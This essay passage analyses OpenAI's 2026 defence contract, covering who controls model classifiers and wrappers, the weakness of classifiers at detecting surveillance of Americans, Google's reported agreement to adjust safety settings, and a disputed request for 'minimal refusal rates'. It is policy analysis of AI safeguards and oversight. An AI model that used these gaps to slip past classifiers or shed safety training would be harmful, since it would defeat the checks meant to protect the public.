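Whoever operates the model also controls its wrapper, and a powerful customer may want some control over it. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the classified networks of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. OpenAI also says it won't provide models with "guardrails off" or without safety training.

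The promise therefore covers both weights and wrapper. OpenAI will run the models only in the cloud, with its own security-cleared staff involved, and it will run and update the classifiers itself. The other commitments depend largely on the cloud-only condition, since OpenAI couldn't update a filter on weapons or other equipment that carried their own copies of the model.

The contract language that OpenAI quotes is less clear. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the promise of full discretion appears only in OpenAI's description. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the department could argue that OpenAI was withholding a use it had paid for, and the published clauses don't settle who would win. Mowshowitz notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's existing defence contract had no such clause, and that such explicit language is unusual in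 defence contracts.

OpenAI expects its classifiers to help verify that the department doesn't cross three red lines, including mass domestic surveillance. After widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. But in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) points out that the government generally treats Americans' data in bulk purchases as incidental. He gives the example of location data from a prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were American, the military would hold records on nearly a million Americans. A classifier that reads a request to sort those records can't easily tell whether anyone is tracking Americans on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing context applies to this filter as much as to a model.

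In April, Google reportedly accepted different terms, agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). A wrapper that is easy to adjust is an advantage only as long as the company decides how to adjust it.

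The department also seems to have wanted more from OpenAI than the company says it gave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In one of them, an update to a 2025 deal worth up to $200 million, the department asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

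OpenAI says this was an early draft with wording it rejected, and that the signed contract doesn't include that wording. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received carried a draft label. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

The disputed phrase doesn't specify where the refusals should be removed. OpenAI could meet such a request by loosening its filters, a change it could later reverse, or by training a model to refuse less. The second option would create another set of weights to protect, and OpenAI could still truthfully call the model safety-trained.
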